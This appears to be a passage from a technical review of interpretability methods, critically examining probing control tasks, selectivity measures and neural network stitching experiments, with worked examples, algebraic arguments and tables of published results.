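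They are right that control accuracy depends on the representation, because no probe can give different labels to two words with identical vectors. Control accuracy measures both how easily a probe can identify words from the representation and how many labels the probe can store. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers relies on this dependence, since only the representation changes between layers. Elsewhere in their paper, they describe the probe and the representation as jointly responsible for a score, which is more accurate than "only the probe".

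The control task may still have judged the prompting probe correctly. Randomising GPT-2 removes its knowledge of language, but it also damages the layers that the prompting probe uses to produce an answer. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that the trained vectors steer the layers of a trained model, while noise in a random model interferes. The 13% therefore shows that this probe can't learn tagging with a randomised decoder. The 74% is more relevant to what the probe could have learned on the trained GPT-2, and it is high. A stitched network has the same design, with a small trained part and frozen layers that do the rest of the computation.

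Researchers still make the assumption that Li and colleagues questioned. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, attributes above-chance accuracy on a control task to the probe's capacity, not to the representation.

### Does high selectivity show genuine encoding?

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that high selectivity indicates that a probe succeeds because the representation "genuinely encodes" the property. This claim is too strong, as an invented example shows.

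Suppose a language has 1,000 equally common words and ten equally common tags. It also has ten word endings, each shared by 100 words and always paired with one tag. If a representation stores only a word's ending, a linear probe on it scores 100% on the real task. On the control task, the 100 words with the same ending have unrelated labels, so the probe can only predict the most common label for each ending and is right about 15% of the time. Its selectivity is about 85 points, even though the representation contains only spelling information.

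The representation does encode the tag if "encode" means only that a probe can recover it, but that was already clear from the 100% accuracy, and the control task added nothing. Selectivity can't show that the network represents parts of speech as such. A control task of this kind tests only for memorising labels word by word, so a probe that uses a cue shared by many words, such as an ending that determines the tag, will pass. Just before discussing control tasks, Barez and colleagues warn that probes can pick up features that merely correlate with a property, and they give word frequency and part of speech as an example.

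Low control accuracy is also ambiguous. It can mean that the probe has little capacity to memorise, or that the representation makes words hard to tell apart, which is not a property of the probe. In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) measured part-of-speech selectivity in seven language models for six languages. Selectivity was low in the early layers, rose through the middle ones and dipped slightly at the end. They interpret this pattern as the distribution of grammatical information across layers, but part of the rise may come from words becoming harder to tell apart in deeper layers, as seems to happen between ELMo's two layers.

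Control accuracy can understate how much memorisation helps on the real task, because real tags are easier to memorise than random ones. Similar words tend to have the same tag, so a probe that can't store 1,000 arbitrary labels may still store a rough list of which groups of words are nouns. Subtracting control accuracy therefore doesn't isolate the representation's contribution to the score, although Aduah and Meyer describe selectivity as doing so.

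In the word-endings example, it is better to test the suspected cue directly. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model has seen benchmark questions in training, compares two sets of questions that may also differ in style. It therefore requires two controls: a task with randomised labels and the strongest classifier that can be built from the surface differences between the sets. In the invented language, a classifier given only the endings would score 100% and expose the problem.

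### Controls in recent probing work

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had language models reason in writing before answering, then copied hidden states from that reasoning into a run where the model had to answer at once. They labeled each state by whether the resulting answer was correct, and trained linear probes to predict this label on 25 tasks. They cite Hewitt and Liang to support the idea that linear probes are too simple to learn the task themselves. The linear probe's 71.2% control accuracy on ELMo is a reason to be less sure of that, but Mehrafarin and Konstas also ran their own controls, which they built around a specific confound.

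Position is a confound because states from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by estimating how far along a state is. In one control, Mehrafarin and Konstas gave all states at the same position a single random label, which is Hewitt and Liang's method with positions in place of word types. In the other, they shuffled the real labels among the states at each position, so that each position kept its true success rate but nothing else about a state could help predict its label. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random successful state above a random unsuccessful one, where 0.5 is guessing.

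| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The probes can read position to some extent, but position predicts success only 0.03 to 0.05 above guessing, which is good evidence that it doesn't explain the result. The real probe beat the shuffled control on every task for both models, though its score for Qwen on a causal judgement task was only 0.524. The shuffled control doesn't rule out other cues, such as which word a state belongs to, because shuffling removes those along with everything else.

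Some recent controls drop Hewitt and Liang's structure requirement, which changes what they measure. *Refit the Probe* (2026) creates its control labels by shuffling complete label sequences across inputs. Control accuracy stayed at the baseline on all three tasks, for example between 0.498 and 0.502 on a parity task with a baseline of 0.5. A probe of any size would score at the baseline on inputs it didn't see in training, because the shuffled labels follow no rule that it could apply to them. Such a control can reveal a leak in the evaluation, but it can't show that the probe has little capacity to memorise.

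A control can also reveal a flaw in the score. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes a probe that seemed to recover the answer in an object-colour task from six language models, with the right answer among its top ten guesses at least 82% of the time. The control probe did as well or better on all six, scoring 88.2% against 82.4% on the base Llama model. The paper treats this as six false positives avoided, and also as support for the claim that none of the tested decoders could recover the colour. The support for that claim is weak because there are only about eight colours, so a probe can get a high top-ten score by always listing the common ones, whatever the representation contains.

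Most of these results depend on a random draw, and one draw may be unrepresentative. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) studies probes built from examples separate from the data they score. It compares each probe with randomised labels and with randomised directions. The two controls differed more in their spread than in their averages, so the paper expresses each result relative to the spread of its control. Selectivity based on one random assignment of labels does not measure that spread.

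Some researchers instead prevent memorisation by how they split the data. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) trained probes to count how often a letter occurs in a word, with no word in both the training and test sets. They therefore saw no need for a control task. They are right about memorised words, because Hewitt and Liang's formula then puts the ceiling of a word-type control at chance. But the split doesn't remove cues that different words share. Words with three *p*s tend to be longer than words with one, so a probe that only estimates length would do better than chance on new words.

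Control tasks also need units that recur with the same label. Aduah and Meyer could give each word a random tag, but they found no obvious way to extend this to names that span several words. They used randomly initialised copies of each model as control representations for these names instead. They did much the same for classifying news articles by topic, with an untrained LSTM as the baseline, because random word labels don't define a label for a whole text.

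## Control tasks applied to stitching

Hewitt and Liang built control tasks for text by giving arbitrary labels to word types. To build one for stitching image classifiers, an experimenter can give arbitrary labels to the classes instead, or to finer groups within a class, such as breeds of dog.

### Selectivity for a stitch

Take one sender, one receiver, one family of permitted stitches and one training procedure. Train a stitch on the real labels, train another from the same starting point on control labels, and test both on new data:

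stitching selectivity = stitched accuracy on the real labels − stitched accuracy on the control labels

Unlike the stitching penalty, selectivity doesn't depend on the intact receiver's accuracy.

The simplest control permutes the classes, so that every cat has the label "dog", every dog the label "ship", and so on. If no class keeps its own label, an intact network with 99% accuracy scores at most 1% on the new labels, and any higher score must come from training the stitch. But all images of a class still share a label, so the stitched network only has to rename the classes.

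Assigning random labels to finer groups is a harder test. The CIFAR-100 image dataset has 100 fine classes grouped into 20 coarse ones. If the receiver was trained on the coarse classes, an experimenter could randomly assign each fine class to one of the 20 outputs. The stitched network would then have to tell the fine classes apart and learn 100 arbitrary assignments, which is close to what Hewitt and Liang's control task required of their probes. For a network that tags words, the same design gives each word type a random tag.

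An experimenter can also keep the real labels and randomise one of the networks.

| Randomised part | What high accuracy would show |
|---|---|
| Labels, by permuting the classes | The stitch can rename the classes, so success on the real labels doesn't show that the two networks' classes correspond |
| Labels, at random for each fine class or word type | The stitch and the receiver can learn an arbitrary rule from this sender |
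| The sender's weights | The task requires nothing that the sender learned |
| The receiver's weights | The task requires nothing that the receiver learned |

No published stitching experiment seems to have used random labels for word types or fine classes. Researchers have tried versions of the other three controls, mostly with untrained networks.

### Untrained senders and receivers

To support their claim that stitching is not learning, Bansal and colleagues used the untrained sender described earlier, whose penalty was high only at the later joins. They trained the stitch on the real labels, ran the test on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and took the high penalties as confirmation that the stitch was not learning the task.

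This control representation shows that the stitch and the receiver can't classify images well from late random features, so a low penalty with a trained sender at those joins must depend on the sender's training. But it doesn't show what the stitch could learn from a trained sender. A well-trained sender keeps the classes far apart in its late layers, and a linear map can often assign any label to well-separated groups. The same stitch could therefore fail on the untrained sender with real labels and succeed on the trained sender with arbitrary ones. To test this, an experimenter has to keep the trained sender and change the labels.

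Bansal and colleagues did use random labels in another experiment, but only to train the sender. They still trained the stitch on the real labels, so this too was a control representation. Insulla and colleagues suggest measuring "unwanted learning" by stitching from a randomly initialised network, which has the same limitation.

Hernandez and colleagues randomised the receiver as well. They reasoned that a stitch powerful enough to learn any transformation would reach high accuracy even with untrained networks, which would make the method uninformative. Accuracy was mostly low. They attributed the successes at early layers with an untrained sender to the stitch undoing the few random layers below it.

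An untrained receiver is a weak control. At the last join, training the receiver usually makes no difference to the best score. At earlier joins, the receiver's random upper layers may decode badly, as in Li and colleagues' test with a randomised GPT-2, so low accuracy doesn't show what the stitch could learn with a trained receiver.

Some experimenters stitch a network to itself, which randomises nothing. Mai and colleagues use self-stitching to separate the benefit of a second network from the benefit of an extra trained layer. They also say that a pair of networks is genuinely stitchable if it performs as well as its self-stitched versions. That inference is doubtful because, if the stitch can learn the task from either network's features, all the versions will score well whether or not the two networks have anything in common.

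Self-stitching is more useful when the join itself loses information. *What the Primary Lund Plane Omits* (2026) compares two networks that classify jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. At the join, the sender outputs a single vector of 128 numbers, and a 128×128 linear map carries it into the receiver. The receiver's remaining layers normally process many vectors. The study stitches the two networks in both directions and each network to itself, at five depths and with five random seeds. Even a network stitched to itself loses information in this design, so its score shows how much of the loss comes from the join.

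### Colours and digits

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) make the most direct challenge to stitching in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They object to the inference that two networks capture similar information if they can be stitched together. Smith and Marcu (2024) had already argued in a workshop paper, *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, that two models can reach the same conclusion from very different information.

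Their main experiments use MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with coloured backgrounds. They trained ResNet-18 networks on four versions of the data:

- *Correlated*: each digit always has the same background colour, so either cue gives the label.
- *Digit*: the colours are random, and the label is the digit.
- *Colour*: the digits are random, and the label is the colour.
- *Colour-only*: the images contain no digit, and the label is the colour.

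They then stitched each network into the digit network and trained the stitch on the correlated images. At all five joins, and with every sender, the stitched network was more accurate on those images than the intact digit network. By the usual criterion, a network that classifies by colour is therefore fully compatible with one that classifies by shape.

They also swapped the roles. The table gives accuracy on the correlated images, in per cent, with the join before the first residual block.

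| Network | Intact | As sender into the digit network | As receiver from the digit network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.1 |
| Digit | 97.8 | 99.5 | 99.6 |
| Colour | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Colour-only | 68.6 | 99.9 | 98.5 |

Smith and colleagues conclude that stitching can't rank representations, because taking a negative penalty to mean that the sender has the better representation leads to a contradiction. As the sender, the colour-only network raises the digit network's accuracy from 97.8% to 99.9%, but the digit network also raises the colour-only network's accuracy from 68.6% to 98.5%, so each would have a better representation than the other.

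The contradiction depends on weak reference points. Smith and colleagues write that each of their models scores over 98% on the correlated images, but their appendix gives 68.6% for the colour-only network, which was trained without any images of digits. Almost any stitch trained on the correlated images could improve on that. In contrast, when Bansal and colleagues found that a sender trained on more data improved a receiver, the receiver had been trained on the same task as the stitch.

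The digit network also improved when stitched to itself, from 97.8% to 99.5%. There was nothing to align, so the stitch must have learned something, probably to use the background colour. On VGG19, another image network, self-stitching left accuracy about the same when the stitch was trained on images with random colours. It raised accuracy when the colours matched the digits, and in that case an untrained sender raised it further. Untrained senders also gave higher accuracy than self-stitching on ResNet-18. Training on digits had apparently made the sender filter out colour information that random weights preserved.

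Smith and colleagues also estimated the rank of the activations just after the stitch, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the activations vary. The digit and correlated senders produced clearly different ranks at the joins before the second and third blocks, a further sign that the senders differ. They acknowledge that this is weak evidence about information, because equal ranks would not have shown that the senders were alike.

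In these experiments, a colour network might still pass on enough shape for the digit network to use, or a digit network might pass on colour. Smith and colleagues therefore removed the digits. They took a receiver trained on greyscale digits, with a baseline accuracy of 99.0%, and a sender trained on plain colours, then trained and tested the stitch on plain colours. The stitched network reached 100% accuracy at every join, and the sender could not have passed on any shape because the images contained none.

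The score therefore can't be evidence that sender and receiver share information about digits, and it isn't evidence about what the sender learned either. In the appendix, Smith and colleagues report that an untrained sender also reached 100% at every join, as did the greyscale network when they used it as its own sender. A linear probe on an untrained ResNet-18 classified the colours perfectly at every depth. The result with the untrained sender shows that this task is so easy that almost any sender will do.

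The sender's training mattered more on a harder task. When Smith and colleagues used greyscale digits as the data and a colour-only network as the receiver, a sender trained on digits did better than an untrained one. Linear probes on untrained ResNet-18s classified greyscale digits with 98% accuracy at the first position and 83% at the last. This drop is consistent with the high stitching penalties that Bansal and colleagues found at late layers. A low score from an untrained sender may therefore mean only that random layers have made the classes harder to separate.

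### Shifted labels

Smith and colleagues come closest to a control task. They cut a trained network, rejoined it with a stitch and trained the stitch on the network's own data with every label shifted by one, so a 7 was labelled 8 and a 9 was labelled 0. They did this for networks trained on greyscale digits, on plain colours and on the correlated images.

The shifted labels were as easy to learn as the real ones at the later joins. At early joins, the greyscale network always lost some accuracy, while the colour-only network sometimes reached 100% even before the first block. Smith and colleagues tried every possible shift on one greyscale network, and all the nonzero shifts gave a similar pattern. They point out that the network must represent a 0 and a 1 differently to tell them apart, yet the stitch made the receiver treat one as the other.

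At the last join, this result is a mathematical necessity. Suppose that only the linear classifier Uz + b remains above the join, and that U has full row rank, so that UU⁺ = I. Let P be a permutation matrix, which puts the class scores in a new order. In self-stitching, the sender's features are the receiver's own features z. Choose the stitch

S = U⁺PU, c = U⁺(Pb − b)

The stitched network's scores are then

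U(Sz + c) + b = PUz + (Pb − b) + b = P(Uz + b)

These are the intact network's scores in the new order. The stitched network therefore predicts an image's permuted label correctly exactly when the intact network predicts its real label correctly, so the two networks have the same accuracy on their respective labels. Their cross-entropies are also equal.

With two classes, take

U = [[1, 1], [1, −1]], b = 0

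The features (3, 1) give the scores (4, 2), so the first class wins. The formula for swapping the classes gives S = [[1, 0], [0, −1]], which flips the sign of the second feature. The features become (3, −1) and the scores become (2, 4), so the second class wins. The same sign change swaps the two classes for every input.

The argument extends to any sender. If a stitch with matrix S₀ and offset c₀ produces certain scores, then the stitch

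S = U⁺PUS₀, c = U⁺PUc₀ + U⁺(Pb − b)

produces the same scores in permuted order. Every stitch for the real labels therefore has a counterpart that does equally well on the permuted labels, and the lowest achievable loss is the same for both. At this join, selectivity against permuted classes is zero for the best stitches, whether the two networks are identical or have nothing in common. Training could still favour one set of labels, for example if the stitch starts as the identity map.

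A language model with more vocabulary items than features is again an exception, because a stitch can produce only some reorderings of the vocabulary. For such a model, permuted labels could be informative even at the last join.

The proof also doesn't cover joins with nonlinear layers above them, such as the early joins where Smith and colleagues find that the control begins to discriminate. They suggest that the classes differ in how well they cluster in early layers. The form of the stitch may also matter. A stitch can shift the label of a plain colour by changing the mix of channels in the same way at every position. Turning an early representation of a 0 into one of a 1 would require moving strokes around the image. A 1×1 stitch can't do that, so it has to find some other pattern that the receiver classifies as a 1.

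A label shift is a much weaker test than Hewitt and Liang's control task, which required the probe to memorize a label for each word. A shift keeps every class together, so the stitching layer only has to learn new labels for ten classes. The experiment shows that stitching layers can rename classes, but not how many arbitrary groupings they could learn.

### Noise, photographs and birdsong

Smith and colleagues also tried larger networks and more distant tasks. In one test they used no sender. They drew a random vector for each class, with the same shape as the receiver's input at the join, and generated examples by adding a little noise to that vector. The resulting clusters contain no information about images. They made 1,000 clusters for a receiver trained on ImageNet, one for each class.

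The other tests used networks trained on real data. One was trained on Stylized ImageNet, a set of photographs altered so that local texture no longer indicates the class and a network has to rely on shape. Another learned to recognise ten bird species from spectrograms (images of sound). An ImageNet network was the sender for that receiver, and the stitch learned to sort photographs from ten ImageNet classes into the ten bird species outputs.

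All the trained networks were ResNet-50s. Smith and colleagues ran each experiment once and did not tune the stitch's training. The table shows top-1 accuracy as a percentage.

| Join before | ImageNet into Stylized | Stylized into ImageNet | ImageNet (10 classes) into birdsong | Clustered noise into ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 58.39 | 10.61 | 15.40 | 4.77 |
| Block 2 | 58.61 | 11.23 | 19.00 | 4.11 |
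| Block 3 | 61.53 | 17.60 | 25.00 | 96.59 |
| Block 4 | 65.31 | 30.26 | 46.20 | 100 |
| Block 5 | 70.43 | 45.45 | 75.60 | 100 |
| Linear classifier | 74.34 | 49.17 | 88.40 | 100 |
| Baseline | 60.18 | 76.13 | 77.98 | 76.13 |

The baseline is the receiver's accuracy on its own task, except in the first column, where it is the Stylized network's accuracy on ordinary photographs. By that standard, the noise is compatible with the ImageNet network from the third block onwards. The ImageNet network is compatible with the birdsong network only at the last join, or from one join earlier if the right answer only has to be among the top five guesses. The Stylized network can't be stitched into the ImageNet network at any join.

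The last join is the least surprising part of this table because the stitched network there is a linear probe on the sender. Its best score doesn't depend on whether the receiver was trained on birdsong or photographs. The 88.4% measures how well the stitch learned to separate ten kinds of photograph using ImageNet features. The 49.17% is close to the 56.18% that the Stylized network scores alone on its own images, and the 74.34% is close to the ImageNet network's own 76.13%. In both cases the sender's quality explains most of the score, so the failure to stitch Stylized into ImageNet is weak evidence about whether the two networks are compatible.

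The 100% for noise at this join also follows from algebra. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features before its classifier. A thousand random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are almost certainly linearly independent, so a linear map can send each one to any target. If the clusters are tight enough, the map can classify all of them perfectly.

The joins before the third, fourth and fifth blocks are stronger evidence for Smith and colleagues, because the noise must pass through nonlinear layers trained on photographs and still produces the intended class almost every time. The receiver never gets such activations from photographs, so a high score can't mean that the receiver is getting the kind of representation it learned to use.

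Smith and colleagues also stitched autoencoders, networks that compress an image with an encoder and reconstruct it with a decoder. They paired the classes of Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, with digits, such as bags with 0 and coats with 1. A stitch trained on these pairs converted the clothing encoder's output into a form that the digit decoder could turn into an image of a digit. The pairing is arbitrary, so this too resembles a control task, but they judged the results only by eye. The digits were often blurry, probably because the training matched images at random within each pair of classes and the stitch learned an average.

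### Are separated clusters enough?

Smith and colleagues think these stitches work largely because the senders' representations form well-separated clusters. The stitch has to move each cluster to a place where the receiver gives the desired output, whether the clusters come from birdsong, photographs or a random number generator. Smith and colleagues describe the stitch and the receiver together as "a complex but fixed probe".

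To test this, they widened the noise clusters at the join before the third block of two ResNet-18s. With a digit network as receiver, accuracy fell from 99.7% at a radius of 0.5 to 96.0% at a radius of 1.0. With a colour-only network, it fell from 99.8% to 96.6%. Both drops are in the predicted direction, but any classifier does worse when classes overlap, so the test doesn't show that clustering explains why real networks can be stitched.

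The explanation is convincing for late joins, and the algebra supports it at the last one. It is incomplete for early joins, because the classes in a real network have not yet separated at that point. Before the first block, the ImageNet sender reached 58.39% accuracy on a thousand classes with the Stylized receiver, close to the receiver's own 60.18%. With the birdsong receiver, it reached only 15.40% on ten classes, where guessing gives 10%. Only the Stylized receiver had learned to process pictures of objects, so the success of an early stitch seems to depend on what the receiver can do.

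A failed control is persuasive only if the experimenter tried hard enough to make it succeed, and the birdsong stitch in that comparison might have done much better with more training. Both stitches trained for 20 passes through their data, but ten ImageNet classes contain about a hundredth of the photographs, so the birdsong stitch had about a hundredth as many updates. Smith and colleagues likewise note that their noise clusters, which failed at the first two joins, might succeed there with longer training.

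A defender of stitching can reply that most of these experiments test something Bansal and colleagues never claimed. In the original setting, both networks have learned the task on which the experimenter trains the stitch, and the receiver's accuracy on that task is the reference. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave this setting once they remove the digits from the images, which they say they had to do to rule out leaked information. The change also leaves no natural baseline. The birdsong network scores 6.59% on the ten kinds of photograph, and if that is the baseline, every join in the birdsong column counts as compatible.

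The earlier colour and digit experiments are closer to the original setting, but they don't quite fit it either. Smith and colleagues present them as following Bansal and colleagues' procedure, but note in their appendix that previous studies trained and tested their networks on a single dataset. The digit network had never seen colours that predicted the label.

The reply rebuts the claim that published stitching results are mistaken. These experiments don't show that two CIFAR-10 networks with different random seeds have different representations. But the reply doesn't answer the concern about what the stitch can learn, because a control task has to change the task. Hewitt and Liang also measured memorisation by giving their probes labels that the language model had never encountered. If a stitch can learn to map photographs to birdsong outputs, it could have learned the same kind of mapping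 in the original setting, where its success would look like agreement between the networks.

In an earlier case of this kind, Csiszárik and colleagues found that accuracy could drop surprisingly little when they stitched together networks trained on ImageNet and on the face dataset CelebA. They presented this as a sign of how robustly representations match. Smith and colleagues' results make it at least as likely that the stitch learned to connect the representations.

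The experiments show two separate problems: networks that rely on different cues can be stitched together, and a stitch can exploit cues that neither network has learned to use. Athanasiadis and colleagues reproduce both problems and propose a different training method for the stitch that accounts for image changes the sender ignores.

### Interpreting low and high selectivity

If a stitch does almost as well on control labels as on real ones, its accuracy on the real labels is poor evidence that the networks correspond. But low selectivity is not evidence that they differ. A network stitched to itself at the last join has zero selectivity against permuted classes, even though the two networks are identical.

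High selectivity would show that this stitch and receiver, trained this way, could not learn the control labels from this sender. That would be evidence that the stitch had not learned the real task by itself, though the strength of the evidence depends on why the control failed.

A control stitch may perform poorly because its training failed. Csiszárik and colleagues got their most stable results when they started the stitch from the map that best reproduces the receiver's own activations. This gives the real labels an advantage, because the map already takes the sender's activations for cats to the receiver's activations for cats. A fair control with permuted classes would start from a map fitted to the permuted pairs, for example one that takes the sender's activations for cats to the receiver's activations for dogs. Otherwise, both stitches should start from random weights.

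The sender may also have discarded the distinctions that the control requires. If a CIFAR-100 sender merged the five fine classes in each coarse class into a single point, a stitch could still do the real task perfectly. On random labels for the fine classes, the best it could do is assign each point the most common of its five labels, which would be right about 29% of the time on average. Selectivity would then be about 71 percentage points. With the same receiver, a sender that kept all 100 fine classes apart might have a selectivity near zero. The difference would reflect how much detail each sender keeps, and the sender with the higher selectivity would not necessarily be more like the receiver.

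High selectivity also would not show that the two networks rely on the same cue. Suppose the sender represents only background colour, the receiver recognises digits, and each digit always appears on its own background colour. The control task assigns random labels to different handwriting styles within each digit, such as sevens with and without a bar. The sender has no information about handwriting, so the stitched network can do no better than guess the most common label for each colour. Its accuracy on the real labels could still be perfect, so selectivity would be high even though the networks use entirely different information.

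The control labels therefore have to match the question being tested. Permuting the classes tests whether the stitch can rename outputs, though at the last join of an ordinary image classifier the answer is known in advance. Assigning random labels to fine classes tests whether the stitch can learn arbitrary groupings. Testing whether a stitched network uses colour or shape requires test images in which the two vary independently, so that the experimenter can see which one its predictions follow.

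## How the capacity of the stitching layer changes the result

A stitch may fail on control labels because it is too small to learn them, so the outcome of any control depends on the stitch's capacity. The usual advice, from Bansal and colleagues, is to keep the stitch simple so that it can't turn just any representation into any other.

The definition of the stitching penalty supports this advice. If a family 𝒮₂ contains every stitch in a smaller family 𝒮₁, then

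min over s in 𝒮₂ of L(g ∘ s ∘ r) ≤ min over s in 𝒮₁ of L(g ∘ s ∘ r)

Enlarging the family of allowed stitching layers can lower the best achievable penalty but never raise it. A claim that two networks stitch together therefore means little unless the experimenter specifies the family.

The choice of family also determines which differences the penalty ignores. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, the family contains only permutations, so the penalty ignores the order of the sender's units. With orthogonal matrices, it ignores rotations as well. Enlarging the family therefore changes what the penalty measures as well as the layer's capacity.

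### Why "linear" is not a fixed capacity

The capacity of a linear stitch depends partly on the width of the networks. Csiszárik and colleagues stitched pairs of ResNet-20s at up to four times the standard width, and found that wider networks kept more of the receiver's accuracy. In the last group of layers, the standard network has 64 channels and the widest has 256, so an affine stitch grows from 4,160 parameters to 65,792. Wider networks may represent images more similarly, or the larger stitches may correct for more of the differences between the networks. Holding the rank of the stitch fixed while the width changes would help separate the two explanations.

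Bansal and colleagues found that wide senders improved narrow receivers, but narrow senders didn't improve wide receivers. This difference is harder to attribute to the size of the stitch, because a linear stitch between 128 channels and 16 has 2,048 weights and a rank of at most 16 in either direction.

The freedom of a 1×1 linear stitch also depends on its depth in the network. In a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, an early stitch has about one parameter for every 16 numbers it transforms in an image, while the stitch after the last block has about 32 parameters for every number and so has far more freedom.

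Whether a stitch can fit random labels also depends on the size of its training set. An affine map on 512 features can send up to 513 points in general position to any targets. At the last join, a stitch trained on 500 images could therefore fit any labels for them, including random ones. A stitch trained on all 50,000 of CIFAR-10's training images couldn't fit most random labellings of them.

The receiver can add almost any amount of capacity to the stitch. Suppose the sender supplies one number x, the stitch multiplies it by a single trained weight a, and the receiver chooses class 1 if sin(ax) is positive and class 2 otherwise. For any assignment of classes to the inputs 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, some value of a produces it. With a = 11π, the input 0.1 goes to class 2 and 0.01 to class 1, and with a = 101π the classes are reversed. If the receiver only checked whether ax exceeded a threshold,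 the same stitch could only split the inputs at one point. Trained receivers don't apply a sine function like this one, but their frozen nonlinear layers can also add capacity.

### Larger kernels, lower ranks and sparse matrices

Bansal and colleagues varied the kernel width of a convolutional stitch between two ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. They tried widths of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and found little effect on the test error. Between layers of 64 channels, the smallest kernel has 4,096 weights and the largest has 331,776.

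The 1×1 stitch already brought the error close to that of the original networks, so a larger kernel had almost nothing left to improve. The comparison therefore gives only limited reassurance that capacity doesn't matter. Testing a range of stitch sizes would be more informative where the small stitch fails, for instance with an untrained sender at a late join. Capacity clearly matters at the high extreme, since retraining all the layers above the join could hide the difference between a trained and an untrained network.

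Csiszárik and colleagues instead restricted the stitch by limiting its rank to k. They wrote its n×n matrix as the product of an n×k matrix and a k×n matrix, so that only k combinations of the sender's channels reach the receiver. With n = 64 and k = 4, this takes 512 weights instead of 4,096. They tested ranks 4, 8 and 16 on Tiny-10, a small convolutional network. At the same rank, a stitch trained through the receiver on the receiver's outputs was more accurate than one fitted by least squares to the receiver's activations at the join.

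Suppose the receiver has two independent features at the join: brightness, with a variance of 100, and ear shape, with a variance of 1. Only ear shape determines the class. If the sender has both features, the best rank-1 least-squares fit keeps brightness, because it explains most of the variance, and the stitched network classifies at chance. A rank-1 stitch trained through the receiver keeps ear shape and can classify perfectly. Csiszárik and colleagues likewise conclude that the variance of a principal component doesn't correspond directly to the information in it.

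A low rank doesn't prevent the stitch from learning the task. At the last join, the best linear probe for ten classes needs a weight matrix of rank 9 at most, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change the softmax. A stitch needs no higher rank than the probe it reproduces, so a rank-9 stitch can match any linear probe. Limiting the rank did help Hewitt and Liang, whose rank-10 probe lost some ability to memorise, but their probe had to assign 45 tags to thousands of word types.

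To make the stitch sparse, Csiszárik and colleagues added a penalty on the absolute size of its weights and set any entry below 0.0001 to zero. When 80 to 90% of the entries were zero, the accuracy of stitches fitted to activations dropped sharply, but training stitches through the receiver still produced a usable alignment.

In a 64×64 matrix, 90% sparsity leaves about 410 weights, or six or seven for each output channel. A one-to-one matching of channels would leave 64 weights, a sparsity of 98.4%. The activation-fitted stitches therefore failed well before they reached a one-to-one matching, which supports the view of Csiszárik and colleagues that the networks don't correspond unit by unit. But the penalty also shrinks the remaining weights, and the receiver may perform worse on shrunken activations. Refitting those weights without the penalty would show how much of the collapse came from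 setting the other weights to zero.

When a sparse stitch works, the two networks may agree in a few important directions, or a few hundred weights may be enough to send ten classes to the right outputs. In another experiment, Csiszárik and colleagues took pairs of stitches that had reached at least 80% of the receiver's accuracy from different random starts and averaged their matrices in various proportions. The averages worked about as well as the originals at most layers, but not at the first three. This suggests that quite different stitches can succeed at an early layer, so a high score there doesn't identify a single correspondence between the networks.

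### Linear, multilayer and LoRA stitches

Mai and colleagues compared three kinds of stitch between DINOv2 and SigLIP2. The linear stitch and the multilayer stitch (two layers with a nonlinearity between them) treat each token separately. The third is the sender's own next layer, adjusted with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the existing weights and trains a small low-rank correction to them. They rank the LoRA stitch as the most expressive because that layer can move information between tokens. The table gives percentage accuracy on satellite images.

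| Join after layer | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 into SigLIP2, linear | 26.1 | 54.3 | 59.5 | 66.5 | 69.1 | 69.6 |
| DINOv2 into SigLIP2, multilayer | 51.7 | 55.8 | 59.3 | 68.0 | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| DINOv2 into SigLIP2, LoRA | 49.1 | 49.4 | 57.4 | 61.7 | 67.7 | 67.3 |
| SigLIP2 into DINOv2, linear | 50.3 | 56.4 | 60.0 | 65.7 | 69.6 | 71.9 |
| SigLIP2 into DINOv2, multilayer | 53.8 | 53.8 | 61.9 | 69.6 | 70.4 | 72.2 |
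| SigLIP2 into DINOv2, LoRA | 48.3 | 56.2 | 62.4 | 65.3 | 66.2 | 65.0 |

The multilayer stitch has the highest score in nine of the twelve comparisons, so the caption's claim that it "consistently" wins is a little strong. LoRA scores lower than the multilayer stitch in ten comparisons and lower than the linear stitch in ten. Some gaps are tiny. The test set has 1,612 images, so the difference between 71.9% and 72.2% is about five images. The 55.8% score for the multilayer stitch after layer 6 is also uncertain, because the paper's other tables give both 55.8% and 59.8% for what seems to be the same experiment.

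Mai and colleagues suggest that LoRA does worse because stitching benefits from some mismatch between the networks. They argue that if the stitch reproduced the receiver's features perfectly, the second network would have nothing to add. A simpler explanation is that the LoRA stitch isn't more expressive in the way the task requires. DINOv2 and SigLIP2 use different coordinates, and a linear stitch can apply any change of coordinates to each token. The LoRA stitch starts from a layer whose output is in the sender's coordinates, and it can correct that layer's weights only at low rank. It can mix tokens, which the linear stitch can't, but it probably can't change coordinates as freely. Neither family contains the other, so neither simply has more capacity.

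Low-rank updates can still be useful when the aim is to train a working network. *Stitched ViTs Are Flexible Vision Backbones*, which joins pretrained vision transformers into one adjustable network, reports that these updates stabilise training on new tasks.

The gain from a multilayer stitch at layer 2 also depends on which model is the sender. Replacing the linear stitch with a multilayer one adds 25.6 points when DINOv2 is the sender but only 3.5 when SigLIP2 is. DINOv2's early features may need a nonlinear translation, or the linear stitch may have trained badly, as the multilayer stitch did at this join when it started from random weights.

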